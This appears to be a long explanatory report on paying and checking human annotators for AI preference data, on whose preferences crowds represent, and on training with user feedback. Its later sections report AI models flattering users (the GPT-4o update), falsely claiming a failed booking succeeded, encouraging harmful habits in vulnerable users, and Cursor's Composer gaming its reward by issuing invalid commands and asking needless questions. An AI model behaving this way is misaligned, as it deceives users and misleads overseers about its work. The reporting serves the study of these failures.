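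Pay has to vary much more when checks are weak. In the earlier example, suppose the company replaced self-consistency with expert review at c = 0.3. To keep η at 0.95, it would have to raise the $211.10 to about $633 and cut the fixed part from $149.30 to minus $62, so the annotator would start each batch owing the company money. Her average pay would still be $345, but with 100 checks her actual pay would typically differ from that average by about $30, compared with about $5 under self-consistency.

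Poorer annotators are likely to suffer most from this variation. A missed bonus matters more to someone who needs it for rent, and a person with few other options can't hold out for extra pay to cover the risk. The participation condition only guarantees that a contract is at least as good as the annotator's next-best option, so someone with no other work that week may accept a contract that a person with savings would refuse.

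### Passing a check without doing the work

The model assumes that careless annotators guess at random, but real ones can follow a simple rule instead. Someone who always picks the longer answer passes every repeated item, while the careful annotator in the example, with η at 0.95, passes only 92.75%. The company would then pay the careless annotator more. Annotators can also pass by remembering or writing down their first answers.

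Annotators can also pass by using a chatbot. The AI judge described in the previous section repeated its verdict 86% of the time, the same rate as an annotator with η = 0.8 in the example. An annotator who saved and reused the chatbot's first verdict could reach 100%.

Golden questions can catch people who always pick the longer answer, as long as the shorter one is clearly better in some of them. If a reward model selected the questions, they are less likely to catch people who answer with a chatbot, because the questions an AI model is most certain about are probably easy for a chatbot too. Human experts could look for questions that have a clear answer but that chatbots get wrong, though these will become scarcer as the models improve.

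Annotators can also share test questions. If a company keeps reusing a few, annotators who compare their tasks will recognise the questions that everyone gets. Liu and colleagues warn that this makes a small set vulnerable to attack. A larger set that changes often is harder to memorise but costs more to prepare.

In some jobs, the company supplies an AI answer for the annotator to check and correct. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) discusses a finding by Bastani and Cachon (2025) that paying for accuracy in such jobs becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose checking a label takes effort worth 5 cents and always catches a mistake. If the AI is wrong on one label in ten, the company has to offer a bonus of at least 50 cents per correct label to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong on one in a hundred, the bonus has to be at least $5, and an annotator who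 accepted every AI answer unread would still earn it on 99% of labels. Planting mistakes would make checking more likely to earn the annotator a bonus, but annotators would then spend time correcting the planted mistakes.

All of these checks are meant to detect people who want to save effort. Someone who reads carefully because they want to steer the model can pass them easily.

### Paying annotators for agreeing with one another

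Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes that compare annotators' reports, so the company doesn't need to know any right answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005. The simplest scheme pays an annotator whenever she gives the same label as a randomly chosen peer, but this can reward her for ignoring her own judgement.

Suppose two careful annotators label the same 100 chatbot replies as safe or harmful. They agree on 80, labelling 72 safe and 8 harmful. On the other 20, each annotator labels 10 harmful that the other labels safe. If one of them stopped reading and labelled everything safe, she would agree with the other on 82.

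A penalty solves this problem. The annotator earns a point if she matches her peer on the same reply, and loses a point if her label matches the peer's label on a different reply, chosen at random. Two people who both use "safe" most of the time will often match on unrelated replies, so the penalty removes the credit they would get for simply favouring the same label.

| What the annotator does | Matches on the same reply | Matches on different replies | Average score |
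|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 80% | 70.5% | 0.095 |
| Always chooses "safe" | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Preference labels need a slightly different scheme because comparisons that involve the same answer are related. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses three answers to a prompt, A, B and C. Anna compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Carla compares C with A. If Anna thinks A is better than B, she should expect Ben to be more likely than Carla to choose C, because Ben is comparing it with the worse answer. The scheme therefore pays her for choosing A when Ben chooses C, and penalises her for choosing A when Carla chooses C.

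Suppose Anna reads the answers, prefers A, and gives C a 60% chance of beating B and a 40% chance of beating A. Her average payment for reporting her preference honestly is:

2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 points

If she reports B instead, it is minus 0.4, and if she flips a coin it is 0. At 10 cents a point, honesty earns her 4 cents on top of her base pay. Chen and colleagues tested the scheme on existing data about people's tastes in sushi and music. Honest reports earned more than false ones, although the data didn't fit the scheme's assumptions perfectly. Such a test can't show whether people would understand the payments or respond to them.

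Most peer-prediction schemes guarantee only that honesty earns the most on average. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows how honesty can stop being the best strategy when a company pays a bonus for high scores. In one scheme, the peer truth serum, a match earns 1 divided by the label's frequency, so matches on rare labels earn more. In the safety example, a match on "harmful" would earn 5.6 points and a match on "safe" 1.2. Careful reading would earn an average of 1.32 points per reply, while always choosing "harmful" would earn only 1. But always choosing "harmful" would get the top score on 18% of replies, compared with 8% for careful reading. If only the top score earned a bonus, a rater would earn more bonuses by choosing "harmful" every time than by reading the replies.

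One remedy is to turn the score into a chance of winning a single prize. A higher score then always means a better chance, so gambling on a rare label no longer helps, but luck decides more of each person's pay. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the lottery by paying for agreement between rankings. When two people rank the same four answers, each ranking orders six pairs, and both people earn more for every pair they put in the same order. Under the paper's assumptions, an honest ranking gives an annotator at least as good a chance as any other ranking of reaching any given level of pay, so honesty is also best for people who dislike risk.

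One of those assumptions is that the answers look equally promising before anyone reads them, which is doubtful when one is visibly longer or better formatted. The researchers tested this scheme only on simulated rankings and the sushi data.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. It rewards them for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted, and for predicting well. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, write the score as the sum of two parts:

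information score = ln(actual share giving your answer / share the group predicted)

prediction score = sum over all answers of: actual share × ln(your prediction / actual share)

The group's predicted share is the geometric mean of the individual predictions, which is the nth root of the product of n predictions. The prediction score is 0 for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

Suppose ten annotators compare answers A and B. Six prefer A and predict that 20% of the group will choose B. The other four prefer B and predict that 35% will. The geometric mean of the ten predictions for B is 25%, but 40% actually choose it, so B is surprisingly common. Its supporters get an information score of ln(0.40 / 0.25), or 0.47. The geometric mean for A is 73.6%, but only 60% choose it, so A's supporters get ln(0.60 / 0.736), or −0.20.

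| Annotators | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six who prefer A | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.31 |
| Four who prefer B | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.46 |

The totals come from unrounded scores and add up to zero across all ten people, so the company would pay everyone a base amount and use the scores to adjust it.

The minority does better here, which could never happen under ordinary agreement pay. The scheme encourages honesty because people usually take their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who prefers B expects B to be more popular than A's supporters expect. She therefore thinks the group as a whole is likely to underestimate B's popularity, which makes "B" the answer she considers most likely to be surprisingly common.

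The proof requires a large group whose members start with the same beliefs about how opinions might divide and update them in the same way. Ten annotators from different countries meet neither requirement. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, call the assumption of shared starting beliefs the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice. They prove that honesty can be approximately the best choice without this assumption if the group is large and varied enough. Later versions of the truth serum work with smaller groups or drop the predictions, which take up paid time on every item.

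Shared starting beliefs are easier to assume when the participants are copies of one AI model. Mytsyk and colleagues had a model answer true-or-false questions many times while a user pressed it to agree, and used the truth-serum score as the training reward. The model then changed its answer under pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Qiu and colleagues used a different peer-prediction score to retrain a model that had learned to deceive, and recovered most of its lost truthfulness. These results are encouraging for training without human labels, but an annotator may never work out how the score behaves, whereas a model adjusts to it over thousands of training examples.

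### When everyone agrees without reading

Under peer prediction, honest work is usually an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing their own behaviour while everyone else stays honest. But it can also be an equilibrium for annotators to agree with each other without reading the replies. If everyone else labels replies by length, an annotator who reads them carefully will match her peers less often and earn less.

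The penalty for matching on different items prevents people from profiting by always giving the same label, but they can still profit by using a cue that changes from item to item. Suppose careful annotators agree on 73% of preference labels, as InstructGPT's did, and each answer is equally likely to appear first. Under the bonus-and-penalty scheme in the safety example, they would average 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23 points. If they all picked the longer answer instead, they would always agree and average 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 points, more than twice as much, for labels that record only which answer was longer.

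Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that no scheme using only people's reports can guarantee that honest work is the best-paid equilibrium if the company doesn't know in advance how careful reports should be distributed. Annotators could coordinate without conspiring by basing their reports on something obvious to everyone, such as length or formatting. It is less certain that they would. In the experiments that Gao and colleagues review, people reported truthfully in three studies and coordinated on uninformative answers in another.

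Gao and colleagues propose a simpler scheme. A trusted evaluator checks a random share of the items. The annotator's pay for those items depends on whether she agrees with the evaluator, and she gets a fixed amount for the rest. Her best choice no longer depends on what other annotators do, and the scheme needs fewer trusted checks than the peer-prediction schemes they compared it with. They report that a similar system for students grading one another's work was effective in a large class over three years.

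The reward needed depends on how much careful reading improves agreement with the evaluator. Suppose careful reading takes effort worth 5 cents a label and raises the chance of agreement from 50% to 80%. If the evaluator checks one label in ten, the annotator needs at least $1.67 for each checked label that agrees, because 0.1 × 0.3 × $1.67 is 5 cents. For preference labels with c = 0.3, reading raises the chance only to 65%, so the reward has to be $3.33. Trusted evaluation therefore works best where the evaluator knows better, as a teaching assistant usually does about an essay.

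Chatbots give annotators an even better cue than length, because their answers are plausible as well as easy to copy. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) have the company label the items with a chatbot too, and apply the bonus and the penalty separately to the items the chatbot labelled A and those it labelled B. Two people who copied that chatbot would give the same label to nearly everything within each group, so they would match about as often on different items as on the same one and score close to zero. Careful annotators would still score above zero if they agreed with each other in ways the chatbot's labels didn't predict.

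The researchers tested this on 10,461 preference comparisons by replacing some annotators with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, guessed or mostly gave the most common label. Under the new method, a randomly chosen real annotator scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for four older methods and 50% for chance. Some real annotators still scored below the average cheat, so a company that docked pay on this score alone would punish honest people.

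The method also works best when the company uses the same chatbot as the cheats. When the company's labels came from a different model, enough of a pattern often remained for copied answers to earn points. The tests covered GPT-4 and four weaker models, all far behind those available in 2026, and the simulated cheats copied blindly. An annotator who read the answers and then combined her own view with a chatbot's would be much harder to detect.

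## Whose preferences does a paid crowd represent?

Even careful annotators label according to their own tastes and values, and sometimes a few people supply most of a dataset's labels. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains about 169,000 comparisons from 115 people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) that 28 of those people supplied most of the labels. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes another group of annotators that was 89% male, with a median age of 26.

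### How recruitment and pay choose the crowd

An annotator needs an internet connection, an account on a platform that accepts workers from their country and, usually, good English. These conditions exclude a lot of people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers used Prolific to seek participants from all over the world for a dataset they built in late 2023. They accepted only fluent English speakers who lived in the country where they were born. About 100,600 workers qualified, but 69% of them were in the United States or the United Kingdom, and all 6,584 in Africa lived in South Africa. The researchers set quotas to stop a few countries from dominating, but they couldn't recruit anyone from Nigeria or Kenya, where Prolific had no eligible workers.

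The researchers paid everyone £9 an hour. That was less than the UK minimum wage for most adult employees at the time (£10.42), but about eight times South Africa's minimum wage. The offer may therefore have attracted people with an hour to spare in the UK and people looking for a good wage in South Africa. The researchers didn't vary the rate, so their data can't show how much it affected who took part.

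Higher and more varied pay doesn't guarantee a representative crowd either. For Community Alignment, a dataset that Meta collected in 2025, a vendor paid annotators in five countries $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their education and country. Meta wanted the annotators to match each country's generative AI users in age, gender, ethnicity and education. The vendor could usually invite the right mix of people, but those who did the work didn't match it. In India, 69% of annotators were men. In the United States, 42% had at least some graduate education and only 8% had stopped at secondary school or earlier. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Annotators also had to read instructions and explain their choices in English, even if they talked to the model in Hindi or Portuguese.

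Meta also removed more than 350 people who failed its quality checks. Such checks exclude careless workers but may also exclude careful people who write poor English.

### PRISM: 1,500 people and 21 models

PRISM's 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries. Each filled in a survey about their background and values, then had up to six live conversations with AI models. Two were about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of the 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. The task took about 70 minutes, and the researchers said paying participants cost roughly £15,000 in total.

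The ranking of the models depended on who was rating them and what they were discussing. Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, while mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa. Some of this was probably chance, because rankings from random samples of 100 people were already unstable and the project recruited only 88 people in South Africa. Differences in topic can't explain everything, because Kirk and colleagues found that preferences also differed among people who entered near-identical prompts. In one group of such prompts, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

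The researchers then simulated a company that asks one group for ratings, picks that group's favourite model and gives it to everyone. Small groups were more likely to pick a model that served the population badly. A group of 100 American men generally made a worse choice for the US sample as a whole than 100 representative people did. A group of 100 white Americans appeared to make a better choice for the whole sample, but non-white participants were worse off, which a company looking only at the average would have missed.

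No model pleased everyone. Even the most popular one had only a 45% chance of getting an American participant's top rating when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% if people chose at random. All these models are now obsolete, so the rankings don't apply to current ones. The simulation still shows that a developer who listens only to some users can serve others worse, although the size of the effect may have changed.

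Demographic differences don't appear in every dataset. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), annotators made about 23,000 judgements about which of two actions was preferable in everyday scenarios. For any given trait, every recorded demographic group chose the action that displayed it about equally often. Similar averages can hide opposite choices in particular scenarios, but a developer shouldn't assume that recruiting by age or ethnicity will capture the disagreements that matter.

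### How weighting can reverse a majority

Researchers can adjust an unbalanced sample by giving some people's votes more weight. Suppose 100 annotators choose between a blunt answer and a gentle one. Eighty of them are under 45, but only half the population is. Each person's weight is their age group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

| Age group | Annotators | Votes for the blunt answer | Share of population | Weight per person | Weighted votes for the blunt answer |
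|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 80 | 48 | 50% | 0.625 | 30 |
| 45 and over | 20 | 6 | 50% | 2.5 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 54 | 100% | | 45 |

The blunt answer wins by 54 votes to 46 before weighting and loses by 45 to 55 afterwards. The weighted result depends heavily on the 20 older annotators. If three more of them had chosen the blunt answer, it would have won after weighting too. The weighted result is only about as precise as an unweighted vote among 64 people.

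Weighting also works only if the older annotators are typical of older people, which is doubtful if most older people find the software too hard to use. It is therefore better to recruit a balanced sample first and use weights for small corrections. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited people by demographic group, then weighted the sample to census figures.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) tested whether representative ratings change a trained model. The study used PRISM's ratings to train several versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. One version gave equal weight to every comparison from the 1,394 people with usable ratings. Another used the same data but gave more weight to people from under-represented groups. A third used only the ratings of a 145-person panel, drawn by lottery to match US adults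 on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. An AI judge then compared the models' answers against principles that a representative group of Americans had chosen.

The panel's model beat the unweighted one in 62% of comparisons, even though it learned from only a tenth as many preference pairs. The reweighted model won 52%. Averaged over many possible panels, drawing a panel and reweighting give each person the same influence, so representativeness alone can't explain why the panel did so much better. The researchers drew only one panel for their main experiments, with just 56 members in the United States, and it may have been a lucky draw. The experiment suggests that representative ratings can help, but it doesn't establish how much.

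### When all the answers express the same values

Annotators with different preferences can't show those differences if they have to choose between near-identical answers. Suppose someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss". A religious annotator may want an answer that mentions faith, but she can't choose one if all four of the model's answers are secular.

Meta's researchers had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, using representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers written to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones, and security or self-expression. Their preferences varied widely within each country but little between countries. Recruiting from more countries may therefore do less to diversify a crowd than recruiting different kinds of people within each one.

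The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 AI models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a combination that only 41% of participants preferred. An AI judge classified the models' answers, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

The researchers found a simple remedy in asking one model for four answers that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of prompts with at least one traditional answer among the four from 15% to 60%. They then trained a small Llama model to favour traditional answers, using an AI judge in place of human annotators. In comparisons with the model before this training, the trained model gave the more traditional answer 56% of the time when it learned from PRISM's original answers and 81% of the time when it learned from the more varied ones.

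Meta used this method to collect Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues also selected a subset of 2,215 people who roughly match their countries' populations in age, gender and ethnicity. They couldn't balance the subset by education, and they warn against treating it as fully representative.

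### Asking the public about the rules

Developers can also ask people what rules a model should follow. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to rank priorities for making AI safe, according to CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization*. OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider the results and respond.

The Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic trained a model on rules from the public. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe how 1,002 American adults proposed 1,127 principles and cast 38,252 votes on them. The sample was representative in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. They had trouble getting usable data in an earlier pilot without this filter.

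To protect minorities, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, then multiplied each principle's approval rates in the two groups. Suppose one group contains 70% of the participants. A principle approved by 98% of that group and 65% of the other has 88% support overall, but scores 0.98 × 0.65 = 0.64. A principle approved by 86% of each group scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second principle would have been included, even though it has less support overall.

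About half the ideas in the public's list of principles also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public's list was about as capable as the one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring method addresses part of this objection, but it protects only the groups that the sorting finds. A religious minority of 2% would be counted as part of one of two large groups and get no separate protection.

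In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to prompts on sensitive subjects. Participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. The announcement gives no rate of pay. OpenAI also had an AI model rank the answers according to the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time, and the largest disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

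OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes, but its own staff decided which to adopt. It didn't ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they wanted. The 80% is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so its rankings may reflect what people tend to like as well as what the rules said.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released the same participants' written reasons for preferring some answers. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The full dataset keeps conflicting views, while a shorter version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, the full dataset has some criteria that favour relevant Islamic context and others that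 oppose religious commentary, but the shorter version has neither.

The researchers tested the criteria on 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. Individuals preferred the answer that better satisfied the criteria in a little over 60% of comparisons, and the criteria predicted the crowd's combined ranking of two answers about 75% of the time. The criteria therefore predict a crowd's preference much better than an individual's.

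### Representative samples, experts or the people most affected

People who favour representative samples argue that everyone who lives with AI should have an equal say in how it behaves. This makes sense for matters of taste, such as how formal or blunt a chatbot should be, but a vote is a bad way to decide how much paracetamol is safe. Participants may also not foresee the effects of a model giving the same answer to millions of people. OpenAI justified its internal review partly on the grounds that people who judge one conversation at a time may not consider the risk of mass political manipulation. However, a company that chooses its own experts can use them to overrule the public. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes combining public opinion with expert knowledge.

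Others would give the most influence to the people a system is most likely to harm. Huang and colleagues note that these people are well placed to recognise the harm. If a condition affects one person in 1,000, a representative sample of 1,000 people would include, on average, only one person who has it, and the rest could easily outvote that person. A developer who wants to know whether a model describes deaf people fairly should therefore pay many deaf people to judge it. It is harder to decide who should have the most influence on contested issues such as abortion, where groups that want opposite answers can each claim to be the most affected.

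### Their own values or the company's rules

This matters most when a company pays annotators for their own opinions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) calls this descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, people apply the view in the company's guidelines. Suppose a user asks for a joke about a religion, and one model tells a joke while another declines. An annotator who finds the joke funny should choose it if the company wants her opinion, but not if its guidelines forbid jokes about religion.

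Commercial platforms mostly sell prescriptive work, in which annotators apply the client's standards rather than their own. Zhang and colleagues note that preference annotators often follow an external rubric. InstructGPT's contractors also followed OpenAI's instructions, and Meta had to tell its annotators not to consider "what you think the company or others might value". Vendors' contracts are confidential, so nobody outside the industry can measure what share of the work is prescriptive.

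The distinction also affects how a company should check the work. If annotators are applying guidelines, it can reasonably tie their pay to agreement with an expert. If they are giving their own opinions, the same scheme would penalise honest people with minority views. Meta instead used test questions where only one answer was about the right subject. If a prompt asked for a school science essay, for example, the wrong answers might be a recipe or advice on booking a cruise.

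Guidelines reduce the influence of annotators' own values but don't remove it. Buyl and colleagues (2025), cited by Sana and colleagues, argue that annotators inevitably have considerable discretion over which answers count as better or safer. If a company pays young graduates to apply its rules, their judgments will mostly reflect the company's preferences, but will reflect their own where the rules are vague.

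## Can ratings from ordinary users be trusted?

Users rate answers to their own questions, so they know what they wanted, and a company with a popular chatbot can collect many ratings for almost nothing. These ratings are good evidence of whether people liked an answer, but weaker evidence of whether it was correct or good for the person who asked. Companies that trained models to get better reactions from users have seen those models flatter people, end conversations early or avoid difficult work.

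### Few users rate, and many can't check

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the heart reactions that people gave to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of its messages received one. The hearts clustered in a few kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often used them to end a chat in a friendly way.

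Such clustering can badly distort the data. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's messages offer companionship and the rest help with work, and users give hearts to 0.5% of the companionship messages and 0.05% of the work messages. The overall rate would be about 0.1%, as at Meta, but companionship messages would receive more than half of the hearts. Collecting ten times as many hearts would not change that share.

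A missing rating is also hard to interpret. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart, so an excellent answer that the user didn't react to counted the same as a bad one. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's predictions still correlated closely (0.95) with changes in the rate of hearts from real users, but the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

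People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know. Someone who asks for the maximum dose of paracetamol usually can't tell whether the answer is right, but a programmer who asks for code can run it. Ratings are therefore more trustworthy when users can check the result.

### How GPT-4o became flattering

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that millions of people used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it reinforced their doubts and anger and encouraged rash decisions.

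OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs down usually means that something has gone wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so OpenAI thinks the new signal probably made the problem worse.

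A small change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal gives a candid answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9.

| Weight on thumbs | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Training favours the candid answer until the weight on thumbs ratings passes 25%, and then it starts to favour the flattering one. A developer who tested only lower weights might see no sign of this.

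The episode doesn't prove that the thumbs signal would have caused the problem by itself. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past chats and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company called its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the model's sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and released it. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, so it favoured much the same qualities as the new training signal. A larger trial would probably have produced the same wrong result with a smaller margin of error.

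On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even if users liked the model. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to keep using feedback but give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

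### What happens when developers train on user feedback

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown that the problem could get much worse. The researchers trained small language models on ratings from simulated users, played by other AI models. In one test, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

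In another test, some simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits such as drug abuse. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity could not distinguish this model from the original.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm, with limited success. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up 75% of it. When another AI model removed harmful conversations from the data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling.

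These were small models by today's standards, and the researchers had made some of the simulated users gullible on purpose. But some real users are vulnerable too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025 and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300, and a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in about one in 1,300. Such risks most often arose through excessive agreement with the user. These figures count conversations, not people, so they don't show how many users would reward harmful answers.

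For a live test at Meta, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted heart reactions. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
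| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. A score based on annotators' preferences fell 16%, which suggests that training on hearts reduced helpfulness, although the paper's summary says helpfulness was maintained. The rise in goodbyes came from the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye over and over to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

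Meta met similar problems with the AI characters it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *CharacterFlywheel* that predictions of users' thumbs up broadly agreed with annotators' preferences about which model was better. But users rarely gave a thumbs up to a clarifying question, even when it led to a good answer, so a reward model trained on thumbs favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, when the character was thanking them or wishing them good night, which rewarded flattery. Meta therefore kept trained annotators' preferences as its main reward and used predicted user reactions only to help choose which sampled answers to train on.

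Users' behaviour can be a better guide than the ratings they give. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the programming company Cursor trains its Composer model on users' responses and produces a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small, but they probably reflect code that worked better.

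Composer also learned to exploit loopholes in its training. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail a task. It learned to ask unnecessary clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Meta had the opposite problem, since its thumbs ratings discouraged useful questions. Each developer had to notice the problem and work around it.

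Written complaints contain more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but researchers disagree about their value for training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on feedback from chats improved results on MT-Bench but not on a harder test. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend asked two models to revise answers from 1,000 real conversations, with and without seeing the user's complaint. They argue that such feedback is useful but that AI judges often fail to notice the improvement.

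| Model revising the answer | Fixed the problem without the complaint | Fixed it with the complaint | AI judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The last column covers only the cases in which the model needed the complaint to fix the problem. These cases suggest that replacing users with AI judges would lose information only users have. The evidence that complaints help is less certain because an AI model also decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. On real conversations, that model agreed only weakly with human checkers (kappa of 0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues had also filtered the complaints. Fewer than half applied to everyone who might ask the same question. Others were personal, such as one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and only later said it should be vegan.

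Mistakes can also build up when a model keeps learning from its users. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small models every night on the day's apparent successes, which a separate model identified from simulated users' reactions. In a customer-service test where users couldn't see whether the task had been done, 80% of the examples this model selected were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The model had interpreted the reactions correctly, but the customers mistakenly believed the task had been done.

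In a shopping test, users could see what the agent had bought, but some politely gave up when it was wrong. One version of the judging model wrongly counted this as success, and three of its five runs collapsed. A stricter version ignored vague reactions. For two weeks, four of its five runs performed about as well as training on the true results, but by day 60 the stricter version was doing no better than a model that judged its own work. Larger models and real people might behave differently, but the test shows why a good result after one round of training may not last.

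### How few votes can move a public ranking?

AI companies use Arena's public ranking to promote their models, so they and their supporters have a reason to plant votes.

Close rankings are easy to change. Suppose a model has won 2,600 of 5,000 comparisons (52%) and the one above it has won 2,650 of 5,000 (53%), against similar opponents. Another 107 wins would put the lower model ahead. If the site has 100 models and pairs them at random, each appears in 2% of comparisons, so a cheat would have to go through about 5,350 comparisons to add those wins, which is tedious by hand but easy for a program. Hiding the models' names gives limited protection, because a cheat can often recognise a model from its style.

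Researchers who simulated such attacks on Chatbot Arena in 2025 found that several hundred to about a thousand planted votes could change a model's rank. Operators can make this harder by requiring a login, limiting the number of votes per account, blocking automated traffic and looking for unusual voting patterns. But a login puts off casual visitors, and a filter for unusual votes may remove honest votes from people with unusual tastes.

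### Raters who want to steer the model

Attentive human raters can also mislead a developer. For example, someone who wants a chatbot to favour their politics may read every answer carefully and then exaggerate their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who care about how the trained model behaves.

They call a training method strategyproof if nobody can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. For every rater:

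expected benefit from honest labels ≥ expected benefit from any other labels

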